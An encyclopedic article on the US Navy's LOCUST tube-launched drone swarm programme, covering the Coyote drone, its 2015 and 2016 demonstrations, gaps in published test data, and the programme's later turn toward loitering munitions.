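# LOCUST: the US Navy's tube-launched drone swarm demonstrations of 2015 and 2016

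## The programme, the Coyote drone and how the swarm worked

LOCUST, short for Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology, was a US Navy research programme that fired small, cheap drones from tubes in quick succession and had them fly as a group under one human supervisor. (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle.) The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds the Navy's research, ran the programme, and Lee Mastroianni managed it. The aim was to reverse a cost disadvantage. Atherton explains in *LOCUST Launcher Fires A Swarm Of Navy Drones* that American aircraft had for decades cost more than the weapons that could bring them down, whereas a swarm of cheap drones would draw expensive missiles onto expendable targets. The programme is unrelated to the Locust laser, a 20-kilowatt-class weapon for shooting down drones that BlueHalo was exhibiting by 2025, according to Janes (2025).

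### What the Navy wanted

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) announced LOCUST on 14 April 2015 at a naval exhibition outside Washington. In its press release that day, *LOCUST* (2015), ONR said the system could launch drones "to autonomously overwhelm an adversary". The military calls this saturation, which means sending more targets at a defence than it can engage in the time available. ONR added that even hundreds of small drones would cost less than one tactical aircraft, and that opponents would have to put effort into countering them.

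Mastroianni described the aims more modestly in an interview with Vice that month. Many people talked about swarms, he said, and the programme was meant to show one working. That meant launching a large number of drones very quickly and then controlling them in a way useful for military operations. Their task once airborne was left open. They might scout, or carry explosives and fly into a target. Seck (2016), in *Navy to Demo Swarming Drones at Sea in July*, adds jamming communications and drawing enemy fire as possible tasks.

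ONR's ambitions later grew. *An Analysis of How the U.S. Government Can Effectively Tackle Supply Chain*, a student report from the Naval Postgraduate School (Warren, Jordan and Hauser, 2019), quotes a 2018 ONR document whose goal is swarms of mixed small drones supporting ground troops in cities. The drones would reroute themselves around obstacles, take orders from a phone or tablet, and receive replacements from land, sea or air as losses mounted. These requirements are for a later stage of the work and are a poor guide to what the aircraft of 2015 and 2016 could do. The report is also inconsistent about when the programme was created, giving 2014 in one place and 2015 in another.

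### A drone sized for a sonobuoy tube

The drone was much older than the programme. According to Parsch (2006), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, ONR drafted a specification in 2004 for an expendable drone that would fit the launch tubes for sonobuoys, the submarine-listening devices that aircraft drop into the sea. The Navy's P-3C Orion patrol aircraft already had such tubes, and a crew could use a drone launched from one to inspect a distant ship without flying up to it. Advanced Ceramics Research of Tucson, Arizona, won the contract and built the Coyote. Its lead design engineer, Lars Studley, told National Defense magazine in January 2006 (reposted by vLex) that an operator would load a mission, choose an area and press the fire button, and the drone would fly itself there by GPS.

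Sources disagree on the date of the Coyote's first flight. Flight International reported in 2008 that a C-12 Huron aircraft had launched a Coyote from a representative sonobuoy launcher in April 2007, and Parsch counts that as the first flight. BAE Systems (2010), which had bought Advanced Ceramics Research the year before, called a 49-minute flight from a P-3 the "first successful test flight". That flight was conducted with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather agency. The 2007 launch may have tested only the release and unfolding, or it may have gone badly. Neither company seems to have explained the difference.

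BAE later sold the business to one of its former owners, who ran it as Sensintel, and Raytheon bought Sensintel in 2015. The timing led to conflicting press reports about who made the drones. Within weeks of ONR's announcement, Defense One's *Day of the LOCUST* named BAE, while the same site's *The Navy is Preparing To Launch Swarm Bots Out of Cannons* (2015) named Sensintel and noted the sale to Raytheon.

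NOAA wanted the Coyote for hurricanes. Instruments on parachutes measure a storm only briefly as they fall, whereas a small drone can stay in it, at heights where nobody would send a crew. The agency and Sensintel made a calibration flight at Avon Park, Florida, on 3 September 2014, and later that month NOAA dropped a Coyote into Hurricane Edouard. By January 2016, AIN's *Raytheon Coyote UAS Hunts Hurricanes* (2016) was reporting a third deployment aboard a NOAA aircraft. One detail of the calibration flight bears on LOCUST. Photographs published by NOAA show a "Coyote pilot station" inside the P-3, from which the crew monitored a single drone. Thirty drones on that model would need thirty stations. (The Coyote's later career, as an interceptor of other drones, began after the LOCUST flights.)

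Published figures for the aircraft differ, partly because the design changed and partly because writers copied from different brochures. The table gives the main ones. Besides the works already introduced, it draws on Popular Science's *The Navy Plans To Launch Swarms Of Drones From Tubes*, from spring 2015, and three pages from the trade site Defense Update. These are *Coyote* (an undated description from the Advanced Ceramics period), a page on the BAE version of about 2010, and a page on the LOCUST tests of 2015.

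| Source and date | Weight | Length and wingspan | Speed | Endurance | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLex, January 2006 | – | – | – | – | 5 lb maximum, 2.5 lb typical |
| Defense Update, undated | up to 14 lb | span 1.47 m | 60–75 knots cruise, 55 loiter | up to 60 min | video or infrared camera |
| Flight International, 2008 | – | – | 60 knots cruise, 85 dash | 60 min at cruise, 20 min at dash | – |
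| Defense Update, about 2010 | 12–14 lb | 3 ft, span 58 in | 60 knots cruise, 85 dash | 90 min | – |
| Defense Update, 2015 | 13 lb | – | – | both 60 and 90 min | 0.9 kg (2 lb) |
| Popular Science, 2015 | at most 13 lb | – | over 90 mph (78 knots) | about 1 hour | – |
| Parsch, updated April 2025 | 13 lb | 0.9 m, span 1.5 m | 55 knots cruise, 70 maximum | over 1 hour | – |

Sources largely agree that the Coyote is about three feet long, has a wingspan of just under five feet and weighs 12 to 14 pounds. Its endurance is less certain. The 90-minute figure appears in BAE-era material and in articles that follow it, but the one flight above with a stated duration lasted 49 minutes, so an hour is a safer figure for the 2015 aircraft. Flying faster also shortens endurance considerably. By Flight International's figures, a Coyote can cover 60 nautical miles (111 km) on a full battery at cruise speed,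 but only about 28 (52 km) at full dash.

Each drone can carry only two pounds, roughly a seventh of its own weight. Defense Update noted in 2015 that a camera had previously used up all of that payload. The magazine suggested that, with lighter cameras, some drones in a future swarm could carry good sensors and others a cheap camera and a small warhead. ONR did not fly this configuration.

### From the tube into the air

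The Coyote's original launch began with a fall. Flight International gave the sequence almost second by second:

1. The aircraft ejects the tube, and a parachute opens.
2. Five seconds later the sleeve around the drone comes off. The horizontal tail unfolds, then the wing, then the vertical tails.
3. For another ten seconds the drone hangs from the parachute while its propeller speeds up and its receiver searches for GPS satellites.
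4. At about 15 seconds the parachute detaches and the drone starts to climb.
5. At about 20 seconds it is in normal flight.

The Engineer's *LOCUST displays potential for multifunctional UAV swarms* describes the LOCUST launcher as a series of tubes, each holding one folded drone. For ground launches of the Coyote, Parsch specifies a pneumatic tube, which pushes the drone out with compressed gas. Wong's *Day of the LOCUST* describes how the front and rear wings and the rudders then swing open and the propeller at the back unfolds. The electric motor takes over from the push of the gas, and the drone makes radio contact with the others. None of these accounts of the tube launch mentions a parachute, and a drone launched from a deck or the ground has no height to lose, so its wings and motor have to be working before it loses the speed that the launcher gave it.

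Mastroianni told Defense One that the programme used tubes because the drones had to launch quickly: "How do you get a lot of birds up in the air quickly?" If a crew launched one drone a minute, the thirtieth would leave 29 minutes after the first, which would by then have used about half of an hour's battery. In ONR's later launch video the interval was about one second, by Atherton's account, so the whole group starts with nearly full batteries. Tubes also take up little room, and ONR listed ships, tactical vehicles, aircraft and other unmanned craft as possible carriers. Mastroianni called himself "platform-agnostic" and saw no reason in principle why much larger Predator drones could not swarm, except that their owners would want them back.

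Even at one launch a second, the drones start out spread apart. A Coyote at 60 knots covers about 31 metres each second, so the first could be 900 metres away by the time the thirtieth is airborne. If the first drone held its cruising speed and the last chased it at 85 knots, catching up would take about 70 seconds. The early drones more likely circle and wait, but ONR does not appear to have published which method it used.

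### How the drones kept together

A swarm here means a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another. Thirty drones flying separate routes would not be a swarm, even though they would look similar from the ground. ONR's release attributes the "autonomous collaborative behavior" to information-sharing between the aircraft, and Defense Update describes a communications network that the drones set up among themselves. In 2015, the drones appear to have used this information only to keep formation, and Wong wrote at the time, "For now, it is a matter of flying in formation."

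The following year, Mastroianni described the drones to Seck as holding positions relative to one another, flying very close together and then changing the arrangement in flight. In 2015 he had told Defense One about a harder goal. An operator should be able to detach a few drones for a task and have them rejoin afterwards. All of this had to run on a very small computer because, as he put it, "I can't put a mainframe computer on there."

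It is unclear who wrote the software. Defense One reported that LOCUST would borrow from CARACaS, the control system that ONR had shown on 13 robotic boats in August 2014, but that the final system would be very different. The boats navigated by laser and radar, which would be hard to fit within a drone's two-pound payload. Air Recognition credits Raytheon with demonstrations in 2016 that "successfully netted together" 30 Coyotes, which could mean that the company wrote the networking software, or only that it supplied the drones and helped to fly them. Warren and colleagues conflate LOCUST with a separate swarm programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), on which a Raytheon subsidiary also worked, so their account does not settle the question.

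It is hard to guess a swarm's software from the make of its aircraft. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017) describes a mock air battle in which two institutions flew physically identical aircraft with different decision logic and communications software. The aircraft on both sides used GPS and exchanged data over Wi-Fi.

LOCUST's algorithm remains undisclosed. The fullest public description, in a report by Warren and colleagues, is general. Each drone carries preset flight speeds and minimum separation distances, and the swarm uses "metaheuristic principles", a broad term for search methods that find good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. The report describes control of the swarm as centralised in some passages and decentralised in others, a difference that would matter a great deal in combat. If one computer assigns every drone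 its place, losing that computer or the link to it can break up the whole group, whereas drones that each work out their own place can carry on after losses.

The general principle of holding position is simple enough to show with a textbook rule. The rule is an illustration and not LOCUST's method:

*correction speed = gain × distance from assigned place*

The designer chooses the gain, which sets how strongly a drone corrects its position. For example, suppose the gain is 0.2 per second and a drone's assigned place is 40 metres to the right of a neighbour. The drone computes that place from the GPS position the neighbour broadcasts once a second, and finds that it has fallen 20 metres behind. The rule adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 metres per second to the group's cruising speed of 31, so the drone flies at 35 metres per second. A second later the error is 16 metres and the correction drops to 3.2 metres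 per second. After ten seconds about 2 metres of error remain. No one steers the drone, and if the neighbour turns, the assigned place turns with it.

Such a rule fails when position reports arrive too far apart. With the same numbers but a report only every ten seconds, the drone holds its extra 4 metres per second for the whole interval, gains 40 metres, and ends up 20 metres ahead of its place. At the next report it makes the same error in the opposite direction. With longer gaps the swings grow, which in a tight formation means collisions. A designer can lower the gain to suit a poor radio link, but the formation will be looser. The rule also only keeps drones in places already assigned to them. Detaching three drones and taking them back requires a way to assign new places in flight, which is a harder problem than staying in one.

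### The operator, and three meanings of "autonomous"

ONR's release promised that a human would always monitor the mission and could step in and take control. Mastroianni told Seck that the drones are "flying themselves" and "the operator's supervisory", able to "reach in and change things". He told Vice that he did not need to talk to the drones once they were launched, though one would still want to know what they were doing and be able to control them. The purpose of this supervisory control is to save labour, since one person can look after a group that would otherwise need a pilot for each aircraft. These public statements leave out what the operator could actually change, such as whether a command went to one drone or all of them, and what the swarm did if the link to the operator failed. The 2018 document that Warren and colleagues quote goes further and sets a goal of no operator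 control once the swarm is airborne, with the person stating only what the mission should achieve.

Officials and reporters used the word "autonomous" for all of this, and it covered at least three different abilities.

The oldest of these capabilities is following a preset route, which the Coyote could do from the start. Studley described it in 2006, and Defense One reported in 2015 that the drone could fly by radio control or along a predetermined path. Following a route this way requires GPS and an autopilot, and the aircraft does not adjust its flight to other aircraft.

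LOCUST added the ability to coordinate flight with other drones. ONR called a nine-drone formation flight in 2015 "completely autonomous", and Mastroianni said this "level of autonomous swarming flight" had never been done before. Both statements referred to synchronisation and formation. A swarm can do these very well without being able to distinguish a target, such as a tank, from its surroundings.

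Critics of autonomous weapons worry about machines choosing what to attack, and nothing ONR published about the flights shows that the drones could do this. The idea entered press coverage through ONR's promotional video, which follows real footage with a computer-generated strike on a village. Popular Science pointed out that the animated drones do far more than the Coyote of the time could. Mastroianni called the strike a "sample mission". In the order he imagined for Defense One, "I need three of you to break off and go kill something", a person decides to attack, but the order doesn't specify who or what picks the target. ONR's 2018 outline for striking a fixed target does specify this. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, satellites, aircraft or troops on the ground identify the target first, and the swarm launches afterwards.

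## What was flown in 2015 and 2016

Navy officials publicly described two sets of LOCUST flights, one in the spring of 2015 and one in June 2016. They also announced a third, from a ship, for late July 2016, but no account of how it went appears to have been published. Nearly all the available information comes from the Navy or from Raytheon, which was selling the drone.

### Spring 2015: Coyote launches and a nine-drone formation

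On 14 April 2015, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) reported about a month of flying "in multiple locations", which it did not name. Shephard Media's *ONR conducts swarming UAV demonstrations* dates the flights to March. They included the launch of an unstated number of Coyotes "capable of carrying varying payloads", though this does not establish that any carried one. In "another technology demonstration", nine drones synchronised their flight and held formation.

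ONR did not say that the nine drones had been launched from tubes, or that they were Coyotes. Several publications supplied those details. The Engineer wrote that the team had "launched nine UAVs together", and Alert 5's *ONR demonstrates low-cost swarming UAVs* calls them Coyotes. But The Engineer was quoting ONR's release and Alert 5 linked to it, so both were probably interpreting the same sentence. Wong reported several recent tests with Coyotes and a multi-tube launcher, which makes a tube launch of the nine plausible but doesn't confirm it. ONR's video doesn't confirm it either, if the hobby site Popular Airsoft described it correctly. Its article *The U.S. Navy Gives Us A Glimpse Of Drone Warfare With LOCUST* says that one drone leaves a tube, nine fly in formation, and then the simulation begins.

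On a cautious reading, ONR had shown a tube launch and a formation flight by April 2015, but had not publicly shown drones launching from tubes and then flying in formation. ONR also did not say how long the nine drones held formation, how close together they flew or whether any dropped out.

Reports in 2016 that LOCUST was first demonstrated in 2014 most likely refer to a demonstration of robotic boats. In July 2016 Rear Admiral Mathias Winter, the chief of naval research, previewed the ship demonstration for Seapower magazine. The article, which UAS Vision reposted, paraphrased him as saying that LOCUST "was demonstrated in 2014". A summary of the same article, Gulf Coast Shipbuilding's *Navy LOCUST to swarm across GoM* (2016), has "first demonstrated in 2014". However, the only 2014 event in Winter's quoted words is the robotic boat demonstration on the James River in Virginia. He called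 the software from that event "the original algorithm set that now has been matured into LOCUST", which supports the view that the drones' code descended from the boat project.

### Yuma, June 2016: about 30 drones in 40 seconds

The main account of the largest known LOCUST flight comes from Vice Admiral Rick Breckenridge, then deputy commander of US Fleet Forces Command. He told a Pentagon audience that ONR had just launched 31 Coyotes from tubes in about 40 seconds at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The drones then flew a series of formations and manoeuvres. Seck reported the remarks in *Navy to Demo Swarming Drones at Sea in July*, and wrote that the flight took place that week and completed a series of land tests. Breckenridge spoke on a Friday, probably 24 June, the date on a Navy photograph of Mastroianni at a Pentagon technology day. That would place the flight between 20 and 24 June.

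ONR had worked up to this number. Winter gave the sequence as "five, 10, 10, 10, 30", and Defense Daily's *ONR To Launch Swarm Of 30 UAVs From Ship* also mentions earlier demonstrations with five to ten drones. Almost no other reports cover those smaller flights. The nine-drone formation of 2015 may have been one of the ten-drone flights with an aircraft missing, or part of separate work.

Raytheon's count for Yuma was slightly different. FlightGlobal, which interviewed the company's John Hobday around the Farnborough air show in July 2016, reported 30 Coyotes, 25 previously flown and five new. Thirty may have been the nominal size of the test. Alternatively, 31 drones may have left the tubes and 30 joined the group, though no source reports this.

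Seck gave the price of a Coyote as $15,000, with a target of $10,000 or less, so 31 of them cost about $465,000. ONR called the drones expendable but recovered them when it could, and at least 25 had come back from earlier flights fit to fly again. This is the only public figure related to losses, but it can't be turned into a loss rate because nobody published how many aircraft had flown in total or how many times each had flown.

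A year later, the U.S. Navy's *Advanced Combat Systems Tech* (2017), a budget paper from May of that year, gave a different number. It states that ONR had demonstrated a system "capable of launching 33 UASs in 40 seconds" and flying them as a coordinated swarm. (UAS, for unmanned aircraft system, here just means a drone.) The U.S. Navy's *Advanced Combat Systems Tech* (2018) repeats the sentence. Neither paper gives a place or date. The matching 40 seconds suggests Yuma, in which case 33 could be a corrected count or an error. But the Navy may have meant another flight, so the figures of 31 and 33 are best kept separate.

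The difference hardly affects how demanding the launch was. Thirty-one launches have 30 gaps between them, so the average interval was

*40 seconds ÷ 30 ≈ 1.3 seconds*

For 33 drones, the launch interval would be 1.25 seconds. Either rate comfortably exceeds the programme's requirement, which FlightGlobal later gave as 30 aircraft within a minute.

At the Yuma rate, a first drone that flew straight on at cruising speed would cover

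*30.9 metres per second × 40 seconds ≈ 1,240 metres*

before the last one left its tube. The others would be strung out behind it at intervals of roughly 40 metres. Suppose instead that every drone flies the same circle, with a radius of about 200 metres. The circumference is then about 1.25 km, and the first drone gets back to the launcher at about the moment the last one leaves. But the group is now spread evenly around the circle, still some 40 metres apart. To bunch up, the drones have to change speed or take paths of different lengths, and they have to do it without colliding.

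The Yuma drones presumably did something of this kind, since Breckenridge said they then flew in formation. Nobody published how long they took to assemble or how many were in the formation.

### The ship demonstration planned for July 2016

At the same Pentagon event, Mastroianni told Seck that ONR would next launch more than 30 Coyotes off the East Coast in late July from the Sea Fighter, an experimental twin-hulled vessel. The swarm would fly its formations and then land ashore. Mastroianni planned to recover all the drones, partly to refurbish them for later tests and partly to avoid sending divers into the Atlantic.

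By July the planned location had moved to the Gulf of Mexico, according to Winter and FlightGlobal. Defense Daily gave the date as the week of 25 July, and FlightGlobal as the end of the month. Neither Winter nor FlightGlobal explained the move or named the ship, so it isn't certain that the Sea Fighter was still part of the plan.

The planned launch rate had also slowed. Before the summer, according to Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2016* (2016), Raytheon was preparing to launch as many as 30 drones within one minute. Winter now spoke of 30 within two minutes. That may have been a cautious upper limit, or ONR may have wanted longer gaps for a launch at sea. The table shows what each figure implies, assuming the stated time runs from the first launch to the last. The final column shows how far ahead the first drone would be if it flew straight at 60 knots.

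| Source | Status | Drones | Time | Average interval | Distance, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shephard Media | planned for summer 2016 | up to 30 | 60 s | 2.1 s | 1.9 km |
| Seck | reported as flown, Yuma | 31 | about 40 s | 1.3 s | 1.2 km |
| UAS Vision | planned, Gulf of Mexico | 30 | up to 120 s | 4.1 s | 3.7 km |
| U.S. Navy | reported as demonstrated, no place or date | 33 | 40 s | 1.25 s | 1.2 km |

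Mastroianni expected ONR to announce the outcome, but there appears to be no such announcement, and no press report from the ship or the shore. ONR did publicise a swarm of robotic boats in the lower Chesapeake Bay, in *Autonomous Swarmboats*, released in December 2016. This was probably the boat demonstration that Winter had promised for September. The apparent lack of a similar release about the drones is weak evidence about them, since an agency can have many reasons for not issuing one.

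Some later statements are consistent with a ship flight but don't establish that one took place. In 2017 Hobday told FlightGlobal that two demonstrations the previous year had been "very successful" and had "met all objectives". The most natural reading is that one was at Yuma and the other on the ship, but the article names neither site, and they could both have been land tests. Hobday also had a reason to describe the demonstrations favorably, since the job involved finding business for the Coyote.

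The U.S. Navy's *Navy Warfighting Exp & Demo* (2017), another budget paper, is no more specific. Its list of accomplishments for fiscal 2016, which ended that September, includes a demonstration of drone swarming "in collaboration with the warfighter, laboratories and operational forces". The entry does not name LOCUST, and the dates fit both Yuma and the planned ship flight. The figure of 33 drones would also fit Mastroianni's plan for "more than 30", but it could equally come from a demonstration on land. On this evidence, the outcome of the ship demonstration is unknown.

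### Had it "never been done before"?

In April 2015 Mastroianni called the "level" of swarming flight unprecedented, but ONR did not define the term. He could have meant the number of drones, their independence from the operator or how they worked together. Two other American military projects are useful for comparison.

In August 2015 the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in California, flew 50 fixed-wing drones at once under a single operator. In October 2016 the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office tested Perdix, a drone small enough to fit in the dispensers from which fighter jets release flares. The Black Vault reproduces the Pentagon's press release on that test, and Defense Media Network's *F/A-18 Super Hornets Drop Autonomous Drone Swarm* lists the behaviours shown. (The latter gives the date as 16 October, while USNI News' *Navy Super Hornet Micro-drone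 Experiment* (2017) and The Black Vault give 26 October.)

| Flight | Drones | Launch method | Reported task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCUST, spring 2015 | 9 | not stated | synchronised formation flight |
| Naval Postgraduate School, August 2015 | 50 | one after another from a ground launcher | two groups of 25, following leaders |
| LOCUST at Yuma, June 2016 | 31 (FlightGlobal: 30) | tubes on land, in about 40 seconds | formations and manoeuvres |
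| Perdix, October 2016 | 103 | flare dispensers on three F/A-18 jets | collective decisions, adaptive formations, "self-healing" |

The claim is better treated as unverified than as wrong. Both of the other flights came after it, so neither makes it false, although if the claim was about numbers, it was out of date within about four months. Evidence from before April 2015 would be more relevant, but there is little of it. The Air Force had released Perdix drones from an F-16 in September 2014, but public descriptions of that test do not establish how far the drones coordinated. Air & Space's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video* mentions a release of 20 in Alaska in 2015 but does not give the month. FlightGlobal notes that the Pentagon did not acknowledge the Strategic Capabilities Office until a year after forming it, so outsiders in 2015 could not have checked ONR's claim against that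 office's work.

Comparing only the number of drones also overlooks how much the aircraft differed. A Perdix weighs 290 grams and flies for about 20 minutes. All 103 together weighed about 30 kilograms, as much as five Coyotes, and a Coyote can carry a payload three times the weight of a Perdix. Fighters carried the Perdix drones to the release point, whereas the Coyotes at Yuma launched from tubes on the ground and then flew under their own power. LOCUST's best case for being first is probably the Yuma launch of about 30 aircraft of this size in 40 seconds, but that launch came more than a year after ONR made the claim.

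Judging by the public descriptions, Perdix seems to have had better coordination than LOCUST. Perdix was described as "self-healing", meaning that the group adjusts when members join or drop out. Nobody reported a comparable test of LOCUST, and FlightGlobal described its software as managing the swarm centrally, assigning roles to individual aircraft and changing them as needed. In July 2016 Winter said that ONR could fly 30 drones and "have four break off and go do something and come back", an ability that Mastroianni had described as a goal the year before. But Winter did not tie this to a particular flight, and the reports from Yuma mention only formations and manoeuvres.

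### Missing measurements

The most basic missing number is how often a launch failed. Suppose that all 31 drones at Yuma left their tubes and flew properly, which Breckenridge's account suggests but does not state. One clean run of that size is still compatible with a fairly unreliable launcher. If one launch in eleven failed on average, and each failure was independent of the others, the chance of 31 successes in a row would be

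*(10/11)³¹ ≈ 0.05*

or about one in twenty. ONR would need to publish results from many more launches, including the failures, before anyone could work out how many tubes a ship must carry to be confident of getting 30 drones into the air.

There are no public figures for drones lost in flight because they collided or could not find their place in the group. No account of the 2015 or 2016 flights mentions jamming or other interference with GPS or the radio links between the drones. The Navy's later plans suggest that most of the work on interference was still to come. The U.S. Navy's *Innovative Naval Prototypes (INP) Adv Tech Dev* (2017) lists robust networks that an enemy would find hard to intercept or detect among the technologies LOCUST was to begin developing in fiscal 2018. The Navy also planned demonstrations with surveillance and strike payloads that year.

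There is no report of the swarm facing a defence, although the programme's stated purpose was to overwhelm one. FlightGlobal traces LOCUST to Navy simulations in which swarms of small boats often succeeded in attacking a destroyer in port. Testing whether drones could do the same would require tracking the Coyotes, trying to shoot them down or jam them, and counting how many got through. The closest thing to an opposed test in these years was a separate project, the mock battle between the Naval Postgraduate School and Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech described it in April 2017 as the first live engagement between two drone swarms.

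## What became of LOCUST and the Coyote after 2016

After 2016 the swarm programme and the drone developed largely separately. ONR tried to make the swarm capable of carrying out a mission, while Raytheon redesigned the Coyote and the US Army began buying it to shoot down other drones. The programme and the drone were reunited in 2021, when ONR ordered a new version of the Coyote for swarming attacks.

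### LOCUST II and the need for payloads

On 25 October 2016, four months after the Yuma launch, Rear Admiral Winter described a follow-on effort provisionally named LOCUST II. According to Defense Daily's *ONR To Integrate Payloads On Swarming UAVs*, ONR would start fitting payloads to its drones the following spring or summer. Some drones would carry the same payload and others different ones, and ONR wanted to show that they could all work together. This is harder than flying a formation of identical drones, which can take each other's places, because the software also has to track which drone carries which payload, such as a jammer or a camera, and send each one where it is useful.

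The name LOCUST II does not seem to have lasted, as the Navy's later budget papers call the work LOCUST. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists the programme as a new Innovative Naval Prototype (INP), a funding category for high-risk projects that typically last four to eight years and end in a demonstration. An INP usually starts with technology at level 2 or 3 on the military's nine-level readiness scale, where engineers have a concept and perhaps some laboratory evidence. It should finish at level 6, with a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

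That is a low starting point for a programme that had already flown about 30 drones together. The Navy probably started there because it now wanted much more than launch and formation flight. Its new aims included small, interchangeable payloads, and swarms that could operate both in cities and against "large-scale anti-access area denial defenses", meaning the missiles and sensors that keep an opponent's forces at a distance. ONR planned yearly wargames to shape increasingly complex demonstrations. LOCUST's cost is unclear because it shared a $37.5 million request for fiscal 2018 with five other projects.

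### The Marine Corps and air-defence phases

The Navy also set up a smaller project to try the INP's technology in realistic missions. It planned to spend $3.5 million on the project in fiscal 2018 and divided the work into two phases, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018).

Phase I was for the Marine Corps. A swarm would help a small unit counter roadside bombs and jam enemy communications. The Marines would launch it from an MV-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, and from a light off-road vehicle or its trailer. They were to buy a new 3D-printed airframe, six inches in diameter, rather than only add equipment to the 2016 Coyote.

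Phase II came closer to ONR's original idea of overwhelming an adversary. An unmanned submarine would launch a swarm to weaken an integrated air defence system, a network of radars and missiles that share information, so that crewed aircraft or ships could follow. ONR scheduled this phase for fiscal 2020 to 2022, two years behind the INP, which first had to develop "the miniaturized payloads required for an operational demo".

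Almost two years after Yuma, the Navy still lacked equipment that was both small enough for the drones and good enough for an operational test against air defences. The Coyote's two-pound limit left little room for it. The 2016 flights had shown that ONR could launch a swarm and keep it together, but not that the swarm could do anything to an air defence once it arrived. The experiment was planned for the spring of 2022, about six years after Yuma.

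The two-year wait was already in the plan when the Navy expected its full $3.5 million, so money was not the stated reason for the delay, but it soon became a problem too. The table compares that plan with the figures in the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The figures cover only this demonstration project and exclude the INP.

| Fiscal year | February 2018 paper ($ million) | March 2019 paper ($ million) |
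|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.500 | 0.013 |
| 2019 | 3.454 | 1.954 |
| 2020 | 2.960 | 2.960 |
| 2021 | 5.948 | 5.948 |
| 2022 | 7.940 | 7.940 |
| 2023 | 8.103 | 8.103 |
| 2024 | – | 8.265 |

The $13,000 for fiscal 2018 was less than the $15,000 price of one Coyote in 2016. Congress had not singled LOCUST out. It cut the whole group of projects from $61.4 million to about $4.5 million, although LOCUST lost a larger share than the group did. The Navy blamed "limitation of funding" and reported only planning and workshops with military users that year. (Its cost table instead lists the $13,000 under the purchase of multi-rotor drones.)

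Phase I also changed. The 2019 work plan mentions launches only from the off-road vehicle and its trailer, though the Osprey remains in the paper's longer-term strategy. The Navy set aside $800,000 for fixed-wing drones from Raytheon and scheduled tests of multi-rotor drones for the summer of 2019. Multi-rotors can hover, which is useful around a suspected bomb, but they are very different from the Coyote. The Navy also extended the Phase II experiment into 2023 and added a third phase from fiscal 2024, with more kinds of targets and launch platforms.

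Neither of the first two phases appears to have produced a published result, but the work was still under way in 2020. TWZ's *Navy Contract Exposes Plans To Launch Swarms Of Drones From Unmanned Boats* reports two LOCUST projects in a Marine Corps technology plan from that year. One would integrate swarming drones with "expeditionary systems", and the other would develop a launch module. Being listed in the plan doesn't mean that either one flew.

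### The Block 3 and the turn to loitering munitions

In February 2021 ONR gave Raytheon a contract worth up to $32.9 million for the Coyote Block 3. This version was a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target. The Pentagon's announcement, reproduced on the contract-tracking site HigherGov, described a "rapid capability effort" to launch the drones from unmanned boats and an unmanned submarine, both to scout and to strike.

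The submarine launch closely resembles LOCUST's Phase II, and the contract's title included the words "Autonomous Swarm/Strike". The announcement also said the work would build on "the Innovative Naval Prototype", without specifying which one. LOCUST is an obvious candidate. Another is Claws, an ONR project to arm large underwater drones, whose plans for fiscal 2021 included a "swarm payload". TWZ thought the Block 3 contract sounded exactly like the Claws work, and found nothing specifically about loitering munitions in LOCUST's plans for that year. The Block 3 probably drew on both. Trimble's *Raytheon Wins $147 Million Deal For New Coyote Demo* traces a later stage of the Block 3 to several years of Navy research and to a system the Army had already fielded, so that stage didn't come from LOCUST alone either.

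It was also a different aircraft from the one at Yuma. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Raytheon for networked swarming unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)* describes a winged drone with an electric motor, like the original, but bigger.

ONR later added $9.7 million to the contract, according to Defense Daily's *Contract Award Raytheon Co Tucson Arizona*. Raytheon was to build a launch-tube assembly into an underwater vehicle and supply drones for a demonstration. HigherGov now lists the contract as complete, but that is little indication of whether a swarm ever left the water. No account of such a launch seems to be public.

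In 2023 ONR awarded Raytheon a second contract, worth about $147 million, more than four times the maximum value announced for the first. GovConWire's *Raytheon Receives $147M Navy Contract to Update Coyote UAS Design* lists the work as a final Block 3 design, flight tests, a new launch module and a fire control system. The initial period of work ran to December 2024.

The label "Autonomous Strike" does not make clear who would choose the Block 3's targets. TWZ notes that operators of most loitering munitions can see what the drone sees until impact and call off the attack, while newer swarms may search for and engage targets either automatically or with human approval. ONR does not appear to have said publicly which arrangement it wanted.

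### Is LOCUST still funded?

The Navy was still asking for money for LOCUST in March 2024. HigherGov's *Innovative Naval Prototypes (INP) Advanced Technology Development* summarises the request for fiscal 2025, which describes LOCUST as a system for surveillance and "precision loitering munitions operations". The planned work included launching from several kinds of platform, refining costs and securing the supply chain. The last two are the concerns of a project approaching production. The Navy requested $131.3 million for all the INPs in that budget line, with no separate figure for LOCUST.

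It is unclear whether LOCUST still had its own funding in late 2026. If fiscal 2018 counts as the INP's first year, fiscal 2025 was its eighth, the usual upper limit for such projects. The project may therefore have ended on schedule, with any successful technology passing to another part of the Navy.

LOCUST's work may plausibly have passed into a Navy purchasing programme called Expeditionary Loitering Munitions. HigherGov's *Expeditionary Loitering Munitions* describes the programme as building on ONR's INP work and using autonomy software that the government owns. Raytheon's Tucson site, which also works on the Coyote, holds most of the contracts for the programme's airborne weapons. The programme's funding rose from $13 million in fiscal 2023 to $249.6 million in 2024 and $588 million in 2025, and the Navy requested a further $125 million for 2026.

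An earlier notice, NAVSEA's *Development and production of a loitering munition* (2022), also suggests this. In it, the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys the Navy's ships and many of their weapons, said it intended to have Raytheon finish developing a loitering munition and then produce it, at an estimated cost of $1.1 billion over about five years. The purchasing programme's four years of funding and requests total about $976 million, which is similar, though that figure also covers seaborne munitions.

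Neither description names LOCUST or the Coyote. Some of LOCUST's work probably ended up in these munitions, given the shared contractor, the ONR origin and the timing. If so, this would be its largest practical result by far. But the work could have contributed a better airframe or launcher and little of the swarming. Buying many loitering munitions does not show that they coordinate with one another.

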